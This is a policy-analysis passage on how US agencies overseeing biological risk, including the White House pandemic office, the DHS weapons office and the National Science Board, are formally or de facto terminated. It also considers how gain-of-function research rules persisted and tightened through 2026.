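Carpenter and Lewis left de facto terminations out of their data because they considered them rare. This probably made little difference for the years they studied, 1946 to 1997. Lewis found 251 endings in that period, about five a year, so three missed cases would have raised the total by about 1 percent.

In 2025 officials emptied USAID, the US Institute of Peace and the White House pandemic office without abolishing any of them in law, so a count of formal terminations would miss all three. If about five agencies formally ended in a typical year, adding these three would raise that year's count by 60 percent. The pandemic office may have been too small for Lewis to include, but the other two alone would raise the count by 40 percent.

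De facto termination therefore seems common enough to distort counts of agency closures for 2025, though it gives little reason to doubt the older counts. These agencies attracted attention because officials had removed their staff, so they can't be used to estimate a new yearly rate. A proper estimate would need staffing records for every agency, including those nobody has reported on.

The distortion also affects comparisons between agencies. Suppose that in one year a government guts five of 100 agencies that have statutes and five of 100 that don't. It formally closes all five without statutes, but only two of those with them, leaving the other three open but unable to function. A count of formal endings would put the annual risk at 2 percent for agencies with statutes and 5 percent for the rest. Statutes would seem to cut the risk by more than half, although each group lost five working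 agencies.

Counting empty agencies as terminated would be difficult because an office can recover. One possible rule is that an office ends when it has had less than a tenth of its peak staff for a year. The pandemic office would meet that test, because it was empty for about a year and one official is only 7 percent of its peak staff of 15. But the rule doesn't work for the biosecurity board, which never had a full-time employee. Under a test based on meetings, that board would have counted as terminated before 2020 and later as active again.

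Boards can also lose all their members at once. On April 24, 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Congress founded the board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation. The administration had also eliminated 152 advisory committees at science agencies, Eos reported. Lewis left advisory boards out of his data, so it would miss nearly all of these losses.

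### The worry that oversight will never end

Suppose AI turns out to add little to the danger of biological weapons, perhaps because growing and spreading a pathogen takes hands-on skills that a chatbot can't supply. A government that had based its oversight on a higher estimate would have trouble discovering its mistake, because if no attack came, officials could credit their tests and restrictions. An official who lifted a restriction would be blamed for any later attack but get no thanks if nothing happened.

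By then the oversight would have supporters, such as companies selling tests, and laboratories that depended on biosecurity grants. The people who lost out would be harder to organize because they would include patients who might have benefited from research that nobody did.

The findings on programs and laws support this worry better than the findings on agencies do. Only about 1 percent of federal programs end outright each year, and Congress repeals less than one major law a year. The breakup of the DHS weapons office fits this pattern. Its programs had faced doubts for years about how well they worked, but Congress kept paying for the work after ending the office. Even if the programs worked poorly, the danger they addressed may still be real.

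The benefits lost to restrictions in this field are also hard to measure. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) examined gain-of-function research of concern, which gives pathogens new or stronger traits that could make them more dangerous to people. GAO found that scientists had learned from such research how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how much it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Opponents of a restriction will find it hard to argue for repeal if nobody can say what benefits it prevents.

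But governments sometimes ease such restrictions. In the fall of 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case instead.

### The worry that useful oversight will vanish

Oversight of biological risk produces few visible results in years without a disaster, which makes it easy to cut. A new administration can dismiss a board on its first day in office. Few people understand both virology and AI, so a later administration that restored the budget would still struggle to rebuild the team.

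AI models also improve so fast that several generations could be released during a two-year gap. If one of those models gave serious help to someone planning an attack, the harm could far exceed anything the government saved by closing an office. People who hold this view can accept that most functions survive, because their concern is that a function could stop for a year just when it is needed.

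Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk under a president of the other party supports this worry, and two of the four cases fit it. Biden's administration opened the AI board and the pandemic office, and Trump's administration closed the board and emptied the office. The DHS weapons office doesn't fit, since it opened and closed under Trump. The biosecurity board has existed through four changes of party in the White House, but its present condition makes it a weak example of survival.

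The pandemic office also gives some evidence about the effects of a gap. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for gain-of-function research, with deadlines of up to 180 days. The last deadline passed around the start of November, but the White House didn't release the policy until July 28, 2026. A former official told NOTUS that it was late because the staff responsible for such policies kept leaving. The delay of almost nine months is consistent with that explanation, though former officials have reasons to defend the offices they worked in, and the policy appeared soon after the interview.

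The DHS weapons office was broken up, but its functions are still funded, which partly eases this worry. It isn't yet known whether the dispersed teams can work as well as one office.

### Rules can outlast the people who oversee them

The US government tightened restrictions on risky biology while these bodies were shrinking. The July 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It also restricts a category called international research of concern. Earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on what the research could lead to (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

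Researchers were facing stricter limits, even though the changes to organizations alone suggested that the government was withdrawing from the field. NIH suspended funding for suspect projects in June 2025, and these remain paused until it writes its own rules for carrying out the new policy, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The termination rates for agencies can't be used to estimate how long such a rule will last. Studies of repeal don't help much either, because they cover acts of Congress, and a president can replace these executive policies without a vote. The government issued policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014, guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, a combined policy in 2024 and the current one in 2026. It replaced its rules repeatedly, sometimes with stricter ones. To estimate a hazard rate, a researcher would have to follow individual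 restrictions through each revision and record whether each was weakened, strengthened or removed.

Rules also differ in how much they depend on a particular body. NIH can enforce a funding ban by refusing to pay, even if the White House pandemic office has no staff. But a requirement to review risky experiments needs qualified reviewers, and a rule that depends on what an AI model can do could become meaningless if the office that tests models lost its staff.

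A funding ban also doesn't apply to laboratories that take no federal money. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including privately funded research, but by December 2025 the government had not acted on this. In March 2025 members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills for an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk biology, but the board would not cover private research.
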